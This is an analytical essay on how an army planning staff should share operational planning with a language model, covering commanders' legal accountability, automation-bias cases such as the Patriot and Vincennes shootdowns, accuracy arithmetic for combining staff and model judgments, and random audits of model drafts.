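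In the U.S. Army, the commander is formally responsible for the plan. Under paragraph 1-82 of *ADP 6-0* (2019), the Army's doctrine on command, commanders are "legally and ethically responsible" for their own decisions and for what their subordinates do or fail to do. They can delegate authority, but they still answer to the next commander up for the results. Their responsibility is therefore the same whether a staff officer or a language model wrote the plan.

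Staff officers answer to the commander for the authority they exercise on the commander's behalf. Each section keeps a running estimate, a current assessment of its own field, which War on the Rocks calls the basic unit of staff work. The format is in FM 5-0, the planning manual that the Army announced in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. If the logistics officer copies the model's fuel figure into her estimate and tells the commander that the fuel will last, she has vouched for that figure.

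Nichols proposes treating AI agents as subordinates, but the comparison only partly holds. The commander stays responsible for what the agent produces, but a human subordinate also answers to superiors, and nobody can reprimand or court-martial a model. When a model does a planner's work, a named officer has to take on the planner's accountability, or nobody below the commander will be accountable for that work.

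### Legal duties in planning

Planners also have duties under the law of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. A stricter rule for attacks, quoted by Queguiner, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Lawyers disagree about whether such rules require a human to make the judgment or only require that the analysis be done. On either reading, if nobody checks whether the artillery is aiming at a barracks or a school, the officers who adopted the fire plan could hardly blame the model.

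The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* contains a similar duty. Section 5.4.3.2, which Lawfare quotes, requires officers to identify military targets in good faith from the information available at the time, and to take feasible precautions to verify them. In July 2023 the Pentagon added section 5.5.3, which explains those precautions. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* discusses that section in connection with automation. When the Pentagon announced the update, it said the law doesn't prevent commanders from acting quickly. So a commander may use a plan that took a minute to write, provided someone has taken the precautions that time allowed.

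Responsibility also falls on both subordinates and commanders. *Brief Overview of the Law of War* (Ney, 2020), by the Pentagon's chief lawyer, lists duties that apply to every service member, including refusing clearly illegal orders (section 18.3 of the manual). A captain who sees that the plan plainly targets a hospital can't leave the matter to the general. The general may be held responsible for a subordinate's breach under *Article 86* of the protocol (ICRC, 1977) if he knew of the breach, or had information that should have warned him, and did not do what he could to stop it.

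None of these rules requires an officer to have written the plan, but the duty to take precautions does require officers to understand it. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) said that this duty continues until the attack, and sometimes during it, and that it falls on those with both the authority and the practical ability to act. Suppose that at 05:40 an artillery officer learns that refugees have moved into a village beside the northern approach. She can cancel the barrage there, but unless she knows why the model included it, she can't tell what will happen to the boats already in the water.

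### Blame without control

People who want the staff to write first argue that a plan's writers already have this knowledge. A planner who spent two hours arguing about the reserve knows that its position depends on the east road staying dry, and knows what else has to change if the road floods. War on the Rocks similarly argues that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one. It proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely keeping the people who coordinate that information and answer for it.

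An officer who approves a draft without this knowledge may also take blame for things she could barely influence. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, the person closest to an automated system takes the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, which protects the system's reputation.

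One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the core, and an indirect one misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted.

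Newspapers mainly blamed the operators. Elish agrees that they made the accident worse, but points out that managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe and that designers had not given the operators the information they needed. An officer with twenty minutes to approve a forty-page draft is in a similar position if someone else bought the tool, loaded the data and set the deadline.

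The Army's rule that commanders can't delegate responsibility offers junior officers some protection, at least in principle. It could also make the commander take the blame for failures by a vendor or procurement office. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a case in which people were blamed for a system's errors. Britain's Post Office had a faulty accounting system, and 736 people who ran its branches were wrongfully prosecuted because others trusted the system's figures over their word.

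Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the system's design and the organisation that sets the rules for using it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, puts more weight on design. It argues that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system, so the government should certify systems before it awards a contract. That is a good reason to test early, but "largely fixed" seems too strong. Kahn and colleagues show that the Army and the Navy ran very similar air-defence systems under quite different rules and training. A chief of staff who can't redesign the model can still decide how long officers get to question its draft.

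Three Mile Island also suggests that officers can be unfairly blamed even when they write the plan themselves. The operators took the blame for overriding the automation, and a local journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had left the pumps alone. Officers who set aside the model's draft could face the same criticism after a failed crossing.

### Answering for the plan that was put away

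The opposing argument starts from that possibility. The Army defines decision making as selecting the course of action most favourable to the mission (ADP 6-0, para. 1-83), which need not be the one the staff wrote. Suppose tests have shown the commander that the model's plans succeed 85 per cent of the time and the staff's 70 per cent. Always using the staff's plan would then lead to 15 more failures in every hundred operations than always using the model's. If people died under the staff's plan when a better one was available, "we understood it better" would be a poor explanation to give their families.

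A commander who chooses a plan with more casualties among their own soldiers answers for it mainly to superiors. The law of war becomes relevant if the rejected plan would have endangered fewer civilians. *Precautions in attack*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists the available alternatives among the factors that determine which precautions are feasible. It also cites Article 57(3), which requires attackers who can choose between objectives offering a similar military advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A draft plan for reaching the same bank without shelling the village is an available alternative, at least if the commander had good reason to think it would work.

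This argument is weaker when the officers have a reason to distrust that particular draft. A commander who rejects it because an engineer reported a flooded bank is acting on a reason unrelated to who wrote it. Accepting a draft that nobody has checked would also be hard to defend, since the Army defines gambling as risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

Authorship may also make a plan more likely to succeed, because its authors can repair it faster when it starts to go wrong. With the rates above, suppose that officers who only checked the model's plan rescue a fifth of the operations that would otherwise have failed. Success then rises from 85 per cent to 88. The authors of the staff's plan would have to rescue three fifths of theirs to do equally well:

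0.70 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.88

That is a lot to expect just from having written the plan. If 80 per cent of the staff's plans succeeded without rescue, the staff would need to save only two fifths of the rest.

### Two shootdowns

Kahn and colleagues describe two disasters that count somewhat against both arguments. But the machines involved identified aircraft rather than writing plans, and the crews had much less time than a planning staff has.

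During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the people operating the Army's Patriot missile system accepted its mistaken target identifications. The system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it mistook coalition aircraft for threats, and those two incidents killed three people. In some of the incidents the system could not fire without a human, who confirmed the wrong target. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found a chain of human and machine failures and criticised the system's displays, software and operating rules.

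This supports the worry about approval without control, since the operators had formal authority but were poorly prepared to use it. Doing the work themselves might not have saved the aircraft, though, because Patriot crews who identify a track by hand judge it from the same speed, position and electronic signals as the machine. A staff that writes its own plan from a bad intelligence summary is also limited by the information it has.

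In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS air-defence system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The Navy had organised its crews to favour human judgment, and several sailors would work on identifying a single radar track. But the ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend.

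The people who answered for that decision had formed their own view of the situation, and it was wrong. That counts against the idea that human authorship makes a decision safer. But the crew apparently failed to take in the machine's answer, rather than weighing it and rejecting it, so we can learn little from the case about commanders who knowingly discard a better plan. In both disasters, someone needed to ask what the decision was based on, and a planning staff with four hours has time to do that.

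### Whether understanding requires authorship

Staffs usually write the plan and commanders approve it. In a cell of nine, most planners know only some of the plan first-hand. The Army's exercise observers recommend handing plans from one cell to another, which assumes that officers can understand a plan they did not write.

The Army also expects subordinates to change plans they didn't write. Under paragraphs 1-59 to 1-64 of ADP 6-0, they should follow a plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act to achieve the commander's purpose, consulting the commander first if there is time. The manual's example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Because they knew what the landing was for, small groups were able to cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attack whatever enemy positions they found.

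The Army chose that story because it ended well, and destroying whatever is nearby takes less coordination than rescheduling a bridging operation. An officer who knows only the purpose of the river crossing can find another way across for one company. But to delay the bridging column by ninety minutes, she has to know which of the artillery, boats and reserve depend on the column. She can learn this from a plan someone else wrote, but her signature on the plan doesn't show that she has learned it.

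One way to find out is to have her explain the plan without notes to an officer who hasn't read it. She should be able to say why the division is crossing there, what each move depends on and what would release the reserve. A fluent speaker can explain a bad plan well, so the listener should also change a fact ("the bridge is ninety minutes late") and ask for new orders. To test whether this check can replace writing the plan, a division could give one staff's finished plan to two other groups, one that has to pass the check and one that only signs. If the group that passed the check then adjusts the plan to a surprise as well as the staff that wrote it, writing the plan added little understanding.

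She can also **name the assumption that would make the plan fail if it were wrong**, and say who will notice if it is wrong and by when. For the crossing, the assumption might be that the east road is dry, with a patrol reporting on it by four o'clock. Evidence for this check is mixed. The assumptions question that Ghosh and colleagues tested did not reliably work better than a plain button. But the staff-college officers who questioned a model's loss estimates found a hidden assumption in an answer they had not written.

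Finally, the staff can **record why it accepted or changed the draft**. Two lines each on the site, the main effort and the reserve would be enough, with the name of the officer who decided and what she checked. The staff should write these before the operation and give reasons whether it accepted or rejected the model's choice.

Such a record can easily become a formality. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were relying too much on its steering software, it added warnings and a written summary that drivers could skip. American regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand, but their case studies don't compare users who met such standards with users who didn't.

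A record can make the blame fairer even if it doesn't improve the plan. After the failed crossing, the investigator could see from the record whether the operations officer had questioned the reserve's position, how long she had to do it, and whether anyone had told her that the model tends to place reserves too far back.

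## Deciding which plans the staff should draft first

The chief of staff decides whether the operations officer drafts a plan before or after seeing the model's, and that decision can differ from plan to plan. A supply convoy and a main attack need different treatment, and a headquarters that has tested its model beforehand can choose in a few minutes.

### The order of work

1. Look up how often the staff and the model were right on this kind of problem in the division's own test. If nobody has tested this kind of problem, the model's accuracy is unknown and the staff should lead, unless it has too little time to produce anything.
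2. Compare today's data with the test data. If reports are missing, old or contradictory, use the model's score from the tests with damaged data. The headquarters should define "damaged" in advance, for example as a fifth of the expected reports missing. Otherwise an officer who dislikes the model will always find a difference, and one who wants to go to bed never will.
3. Ask whether the enemy would gain from guessing the plan. If the best plan stops being the best once he has prepared for it, the staff should have two sound plans ready and draw lots.
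4. Ask the higher headquarters which neighbouring staffs are using the same model for this operation. If many are, the higher headquarters can have the two or three strongest staffs write their own plans.
5. Choose a way of working, and give any time it saves to named officers for named checks.

The choice in step 5 also depends on how much time the staff has. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a town's polluted water. Acting as council members, they argued for or against a settlement the polluter had offered. Some had a chatbot for the first third of the time, some throughout, some for the last third and some not at all. People in a pilot test without a time limit had taken about 20 minutes, so the researchers allowed either 10 or 30 minutes.

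| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who started with the chatbot clearly outscored those who got it late. With 30 minutes, those who got it late scored higher, but the differences among the 30-minute groups could be due to chance. There is strong evidence that the effect of the chatbot's timing depended on how much time people had.

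A plans cell that needs two days for a full planning cycle and has four hours is more like the people with 10 minutes. It might do worst by writing alone for most of that time and opening the model's draft at the end. The comparison is loose, though. The participants were members of the public working alone with GPT-4o, an older model. Their score counted valid arguments and use of sources, minus mistakes, and didn't measure whether they made the right decision.

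The table also shows why the chief of staff should assign each check in step 5 to a named officer. Tripling the time added 3.9 points for people who got the chatbot late, but only 0.7 for people who had it first. Officers who are simply told to check a draft may use their spare hours just as poorly. One officer should recalculate the fuel, loads and timings, another should telephone someone who can confirm the plan's main assumption, and a third should play the enemy.

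Direct military evidence is scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with civilians of similar age and education on a target-identification task, and notes that little research exists on automation bias in military settings. It suggests that the cadets' training makes them more likely to use AI appropriately, but can't prove it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call generative AI's effect on human decision-making "unexplored". That is too strong given the civilian experiments, but fair for planning staffs.

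### Three problems in one headquarters

Suppose that before six o'clock the plans cell must choose one of two roads for a supply column, one of two crossing sites for the main attack, and one of two flanks to guard against a counterattack. The intelligence about the counterattack is suspect. The accuracies below are invented, and the combination column assumes that the officers and the model make unrelated errors.

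| Question | Staff | Model | Combination | Break-even | Way of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road for the supply column | 60% | 90% | 79% | 69% | Model-first |
| Site for the main attack | 80% | 85% | 91% | 94% | Independent combination |
| Flank to guard | 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% | Staff leads |

The break-even accuracy shows when combination beats following the model. The chief of staff also needs to know when it beats the staff. If h is the accuracy of each officer and m the model's, subtracting h from the formula for combination leaves

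gain over the staff alone = h(1 − h)(2m − 1)

This is positive only if the model is right more than half the time. Combination is therefore the best of the three when the model's accuracy is between 50 per cent and the break-even.

For the supply column, the staff should start from the model's draft. The model's accuracy is far above the break-even point, so combining its answer with the staff's would lower accuracy from 90 per cent to 79. If the officers chose a road first and then revised their choice after seeing the model's, they would pick the right road 71 per cent of the time, assuming they took advice at the average rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. Two officers could spend forty minutes checking bridge limits, fuel and whether another unit has already booked the road, while the other seven work on the attack.

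This choice doesn't depend on precise scores. If the model's true accuracy were 85 per cent and the staff's 69, the break-even would be about 83 per cent and the staff should still start from the model's draft. They would have more reason to reconsider if the enemy shelled the same road every night.

For the main attack, one officer writes down a crossing site, with reasons, before anyone opens the model's draft. If the model has picked the same site, the staff goes ahead with it. At these accuracies, the officer and the model disagree 29 per cent of the time, and then a second officer who has seen neither answer decides. (In Berger and colleagues' datasets, 22 to 49 per cent of cases needed a tiebreaker.) The model, rather than the staff, can then draft the full plan for the chosen site.

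The gain is larger if the attack depends on several such choices. Suppose the site, the main effort and the moment to release the reserve all have the same odds, and mistakes on one are unrelated to mistakes on the others. Combination then gets all three right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the model alone.

However, the 91 per cent depends on the tiebreaker judging independently of the first officer. If the tiebreaker in effect copies the first officer half the time, because they trained together or talked over dinner, combination is right 85.6 per cent of the time, which is barely better than the model. The staff should therefore telephone an officer at another headquarters to break ties.

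Combination is probably better than having the model explain its answer and letting the first officer reconsider, though the latter is simpler. Berger and colleagues compared combination with explained advice in 16 experimental conditions. Combination was more accurate in 11 and less accurate in three. All three came from the hotel-review experiment, where people working alone did little better than chance, unlike planners who are right 80 per cent of the time.

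**The exposed flank.** Two sensors failed yesterday and the remaining reports contradict each other, so the chief of staff judges the model by its score on damaged data, which is no better than chance. Combining the model's answers with the staff's would require a tiebreaker half the time and leave accuracy at the staff's 60 per cent, so the staff should lead. If three officers answer separately and the majority decides, accuracy rises to about 65 per cent, provided the same false report hasn't misled them all.

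The scores here are close enough that the size of the test matters. After 120 damaged problems, the model's true accuracy could be between about 41 and 59 per cent, so combination might add or subtract four points. The possible gain is too small to justify occupying a tiebreaker half the time, and an enemy who is planting false reports will be trying to push the model's accuracy towards 41 per cent.

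### A ten-minute sketch

Besides the three ways of working, staffs can use arrangements that take less time. In the quickest, a few officers each take ten minutes to write down the main idea of the plan and the assumptions it rests on before anyone opens the model's draft. For the river crossing, that means the site, the main effort, the conditions for releasing the reserve, and two or three things that must be true for the plan to work. Ten minutes is enough for half a page. Students in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) took about 12 minutes to write first drafts averaging some 360 words, although nearly half said they had used AI.

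Such a sketch needs to help only rarely to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the model's drafts are viable 85 per cent of the time, and four hours of checking repairs 60 per cent of the bad ones. If repairs fall in proportion to the time lost, spending ten of those minutes on a sketch lowers the share of viable plans by about 0.4 percentage points. The sketch makes up for this loss if, in about every 270 plans, it rescues one more than it spoils. It could spoil some because officers who have committed to a site may cling to it.

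The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but indirect. The group that outlined first did well in the essay experiment by Liu, Guo and colleagues. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 American workers wrote professional briefs with a chatbot. One group had to specify the purpose, the reader and the structure before the first draft appeared. That group's briefs were slightly better, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but took 28 minutes instead of 16.

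On a second brief, without those steps, the same group kept most of its lead and took no longer than the others. So people may need some of the extra time only once, while they learn to ask the model for the right thing. But an AI generated the options people chose from, so this is weak evidence for a sketch that officers write unaided. An AI also did the main grading. As in *To Trust or to Think*, the people who did better liked the help less.

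An experiment reported in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* gives a reason to doubt that officers would learn much from the order alone. It assigned 552 American adults to different ways of checking health claims. About eight days later, people whose AI had shown the evidence before its answer were no better at judging new claims than people who had seen the answer first, and may have been slightly worse. But the AI's answers were always correct during practice, so the experiment couldn't show whether seeing the evidence first protects people from a bad answer.

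Nobody has tested a ten-minute sketch with military planners. The nearest case is the rotation at Fort Polk, where the AI drafted an order from the transcript of a twenty-minute staff discussion, according to the Modern War Institute. The rotation shows how quickly officers can supply the ideas, but not whether supplying them before the AI drafted the order made the plan better.

### Using the model to attack the staff's plan

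When the staff is going to write the plan anyway, it can ask the model for a rival plan and use that plan only as a source of objections. If the rival plan crosses in the south, the staff has to explain why it chose the north. The model needs about a minute to write the rival plan, and the officers need perhaps half an hour to sort serious objections from silly ones. This takes less time than writing and developing two complete plans, but the staff still has to write its own draft.

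Zhi and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this. When given 30 minutes, people who worked alone before getting the chatbot wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the settlement, then added points in its favour that the chatbot had supplied. But nearly a third of the 48 used the chatbot for confidence and reassurance. Staffs should therefore ask the model for the strongest case against their plan, since a question like "is this plan sound?" invites reassurance.

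Evidence from groups is less favourable. The review *Who Does What?* (2026) cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate against the majority. The model's arguments had little effect on whether groups used AI advice appropriately. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member said they felt less alone in disagreeing because of the model's objections, but juniors doubted that the effect on decisions was worth the effort. A captain who thinks the colonel has chosen the wrong site may still find it easier to speak after the model has objected.

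Staffs may also forget to consult the model. Chapa and Cantu found that students at the Marine Corps college often took their questions to one another instead of the model. They recommend comparing the team's work with the model's at fixed points, including when the team compares courses of action and when it assesses risk. The college didn't test whether such checkpoints improve plans.

### Drawing a few plans at random

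A headquarters that starts from the model's drafts will find faults only in the drafts that somebody checks. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) bases its mathematics on this problem, that errors stay hidden unless someone audits the decision. Officers will naturally look hardest at drafts they already doubt. That is sensible, but it makes the model seem worse than it is and leaves its convincing mistakes unexamined.

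The division should therefore pick about one plan in ten at random and have officers who haven't seen the model's draft write their own. An outside grader then scores both. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also recommends random selection for part of an audit programme, because checks chosen on suspicion can't show a trend. If a separate draft takes three hours, this adds an average of 18 minutes per plan. To avoid delays, the officers can write their draft the next day from the papers that were available at the time. That is too late to help that operation, but the officers still get practice.

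One bad draft proves little. If a tenth of the model's drafts are bad, seven random checks will find at least one bad draft slightly more than half the time. Hospitals face a similar problem when they watch for rising death rates, and some use a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small departures from the expected result. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes such a chart for cases where clinicians disagree with an AI that judges other AI systems.

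The plans cell could keep a running total that starts at zero, rises by four for each bad draft and falls by one for each sound draft, but never drops below zero. The division would review the model when the total reaches eight, which could happen after just two bad drafts in a row. If 10 per cent of the model's drafts are bad, a false alarm comes about once in 81 checks on average. If the rate rises to 30 per cent, the alarm comes after about 11 checks.

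At one check a week, that means eleven weeks of worse drafts. Random checks are a secondary safeguard against slow changes nobody expected. A headquarters that suspects a sudden change should rerun its stored test problems. There appears to be no published trial of random separate drafting in a military staff.

### Signs of a wrong choice

**The staff's edits make plans worse.** To check for this, the division should keep the model's original draft alongside the final plan and have someone grade both without knowing which is which. Suppose the model drafted plans for 100 road moves and 90 were sound. If the officers repaired four of the ten bad plans but spoiled six good ones, the division would end up with 88 sound plans. Like the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, officers may prefer their own ideas even when the model's are better. The division can remedy this by letting them change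 the main idea only for a reason they can show, such as a load calculation or a new report.

**Officers accept drafts unchanged after the data get worse.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, suggests comparing how often people overrule a machine with how often it is wrong. If a tenth of drafts need correcting, thirty in a row will all be sound about 4 per cent of the time. If half need correcting, five in a row will all be sound about 3 per cent of the time. Five unchanged drafts in a row are therefore unremarkable in a quiet week, but after the sensors fail they suggest that nobody is checking the drafts.

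Familiarity with AI may contribute. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who used AI more were less likely to change their assessment of its plan after questioning it, though the result was barely statistically significant.

**Staff sketches start to match the answer the officers expect from the model.** An officer who has learned that disagreement means waking a tiebreaker has a reason to guess the model's choice and sketch that. In the main-attack example, a staff that is right 80 per cent of the time and a model that is right 85 per cent of the time should pick the same site about 71 per cent of the time. If agreement climbs to 90 per cent and the officers' unaided scores haven't improved, they are probably guessing the model's answer or have picked up its tendencies. If they copied its answer every time, combining the two answers would never need a tiebreaker and would be right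 85 per cent of the time instead of 91.

Officers may agree with the model more often because they have learned from its good drafts, so agreement alone doesn't show that they have stopped judging independently. To check, the division can slip in old problems that the model is known to get wrong. If the officers now make the same mistakes, their sketches no longer provide a second opinion.

### When to change the rule

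Before an operation starts, the headquarters should decide what would lead it to change its rule. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, argues that commanders should set confidence thresholds and circuit-breakers before a fight. White is concerned with systems that act automatically, but the advice also suits planning staffs, because tired planners would find it hard to set a threshold during an operation.

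Some events should change how the staff works that same night. If reports fall below the written standard, the chief of staff should use the model's damaged-data score, which may mean the staff drafts first. If the vendor changes the model, the old scores shouldn't be used until someone has rerun the stored problems. If the enemy has twice been waiting at the place the model recommended, the staff should stop using the model's first choice without a random draw, even though two ambushes could be coincidence.

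Other events that call for a review include an alarm on the chart, the return of a fault that the division thought it had fixed, and serious harm from a plan. The departure of several experienced planners also calls for one, because the break-even depends on the staff's accuracy as much as on the model's.

For the stored problems, the division could adapt a method from *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which deals with models that label texts. The paper recommends using about 100 items (60 typical, 30 borderline and 10 extreme) and deciding how much change is acceptable before looking at the results.

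A fall in the model's score shouldn't automatically change the rule. If its accuracy on supply columns drops from 90 per cent to 80, someone should find out why, but the staff should still start from its drafts because the break-even is 69 per cent. On the main attack, combination remains the best choice while the model's accuracy is between 50 and 94 per cent. If it rose well above 94 per cent, the separate answer and the tiebreaker would make the plans worse, and the chief of staff should give them up.

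Before the division stops using the model for any kind of plan, it should check that the alternative works. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the same warning about switching off an AI that has been catching unsafe results. Even if the model's accuracy on supply columns fell to 65 per cent, it would still be more accurate than officers who are right 60 per cent of the time, and drafting those plans would take the officers hours that they may need for the main attack.
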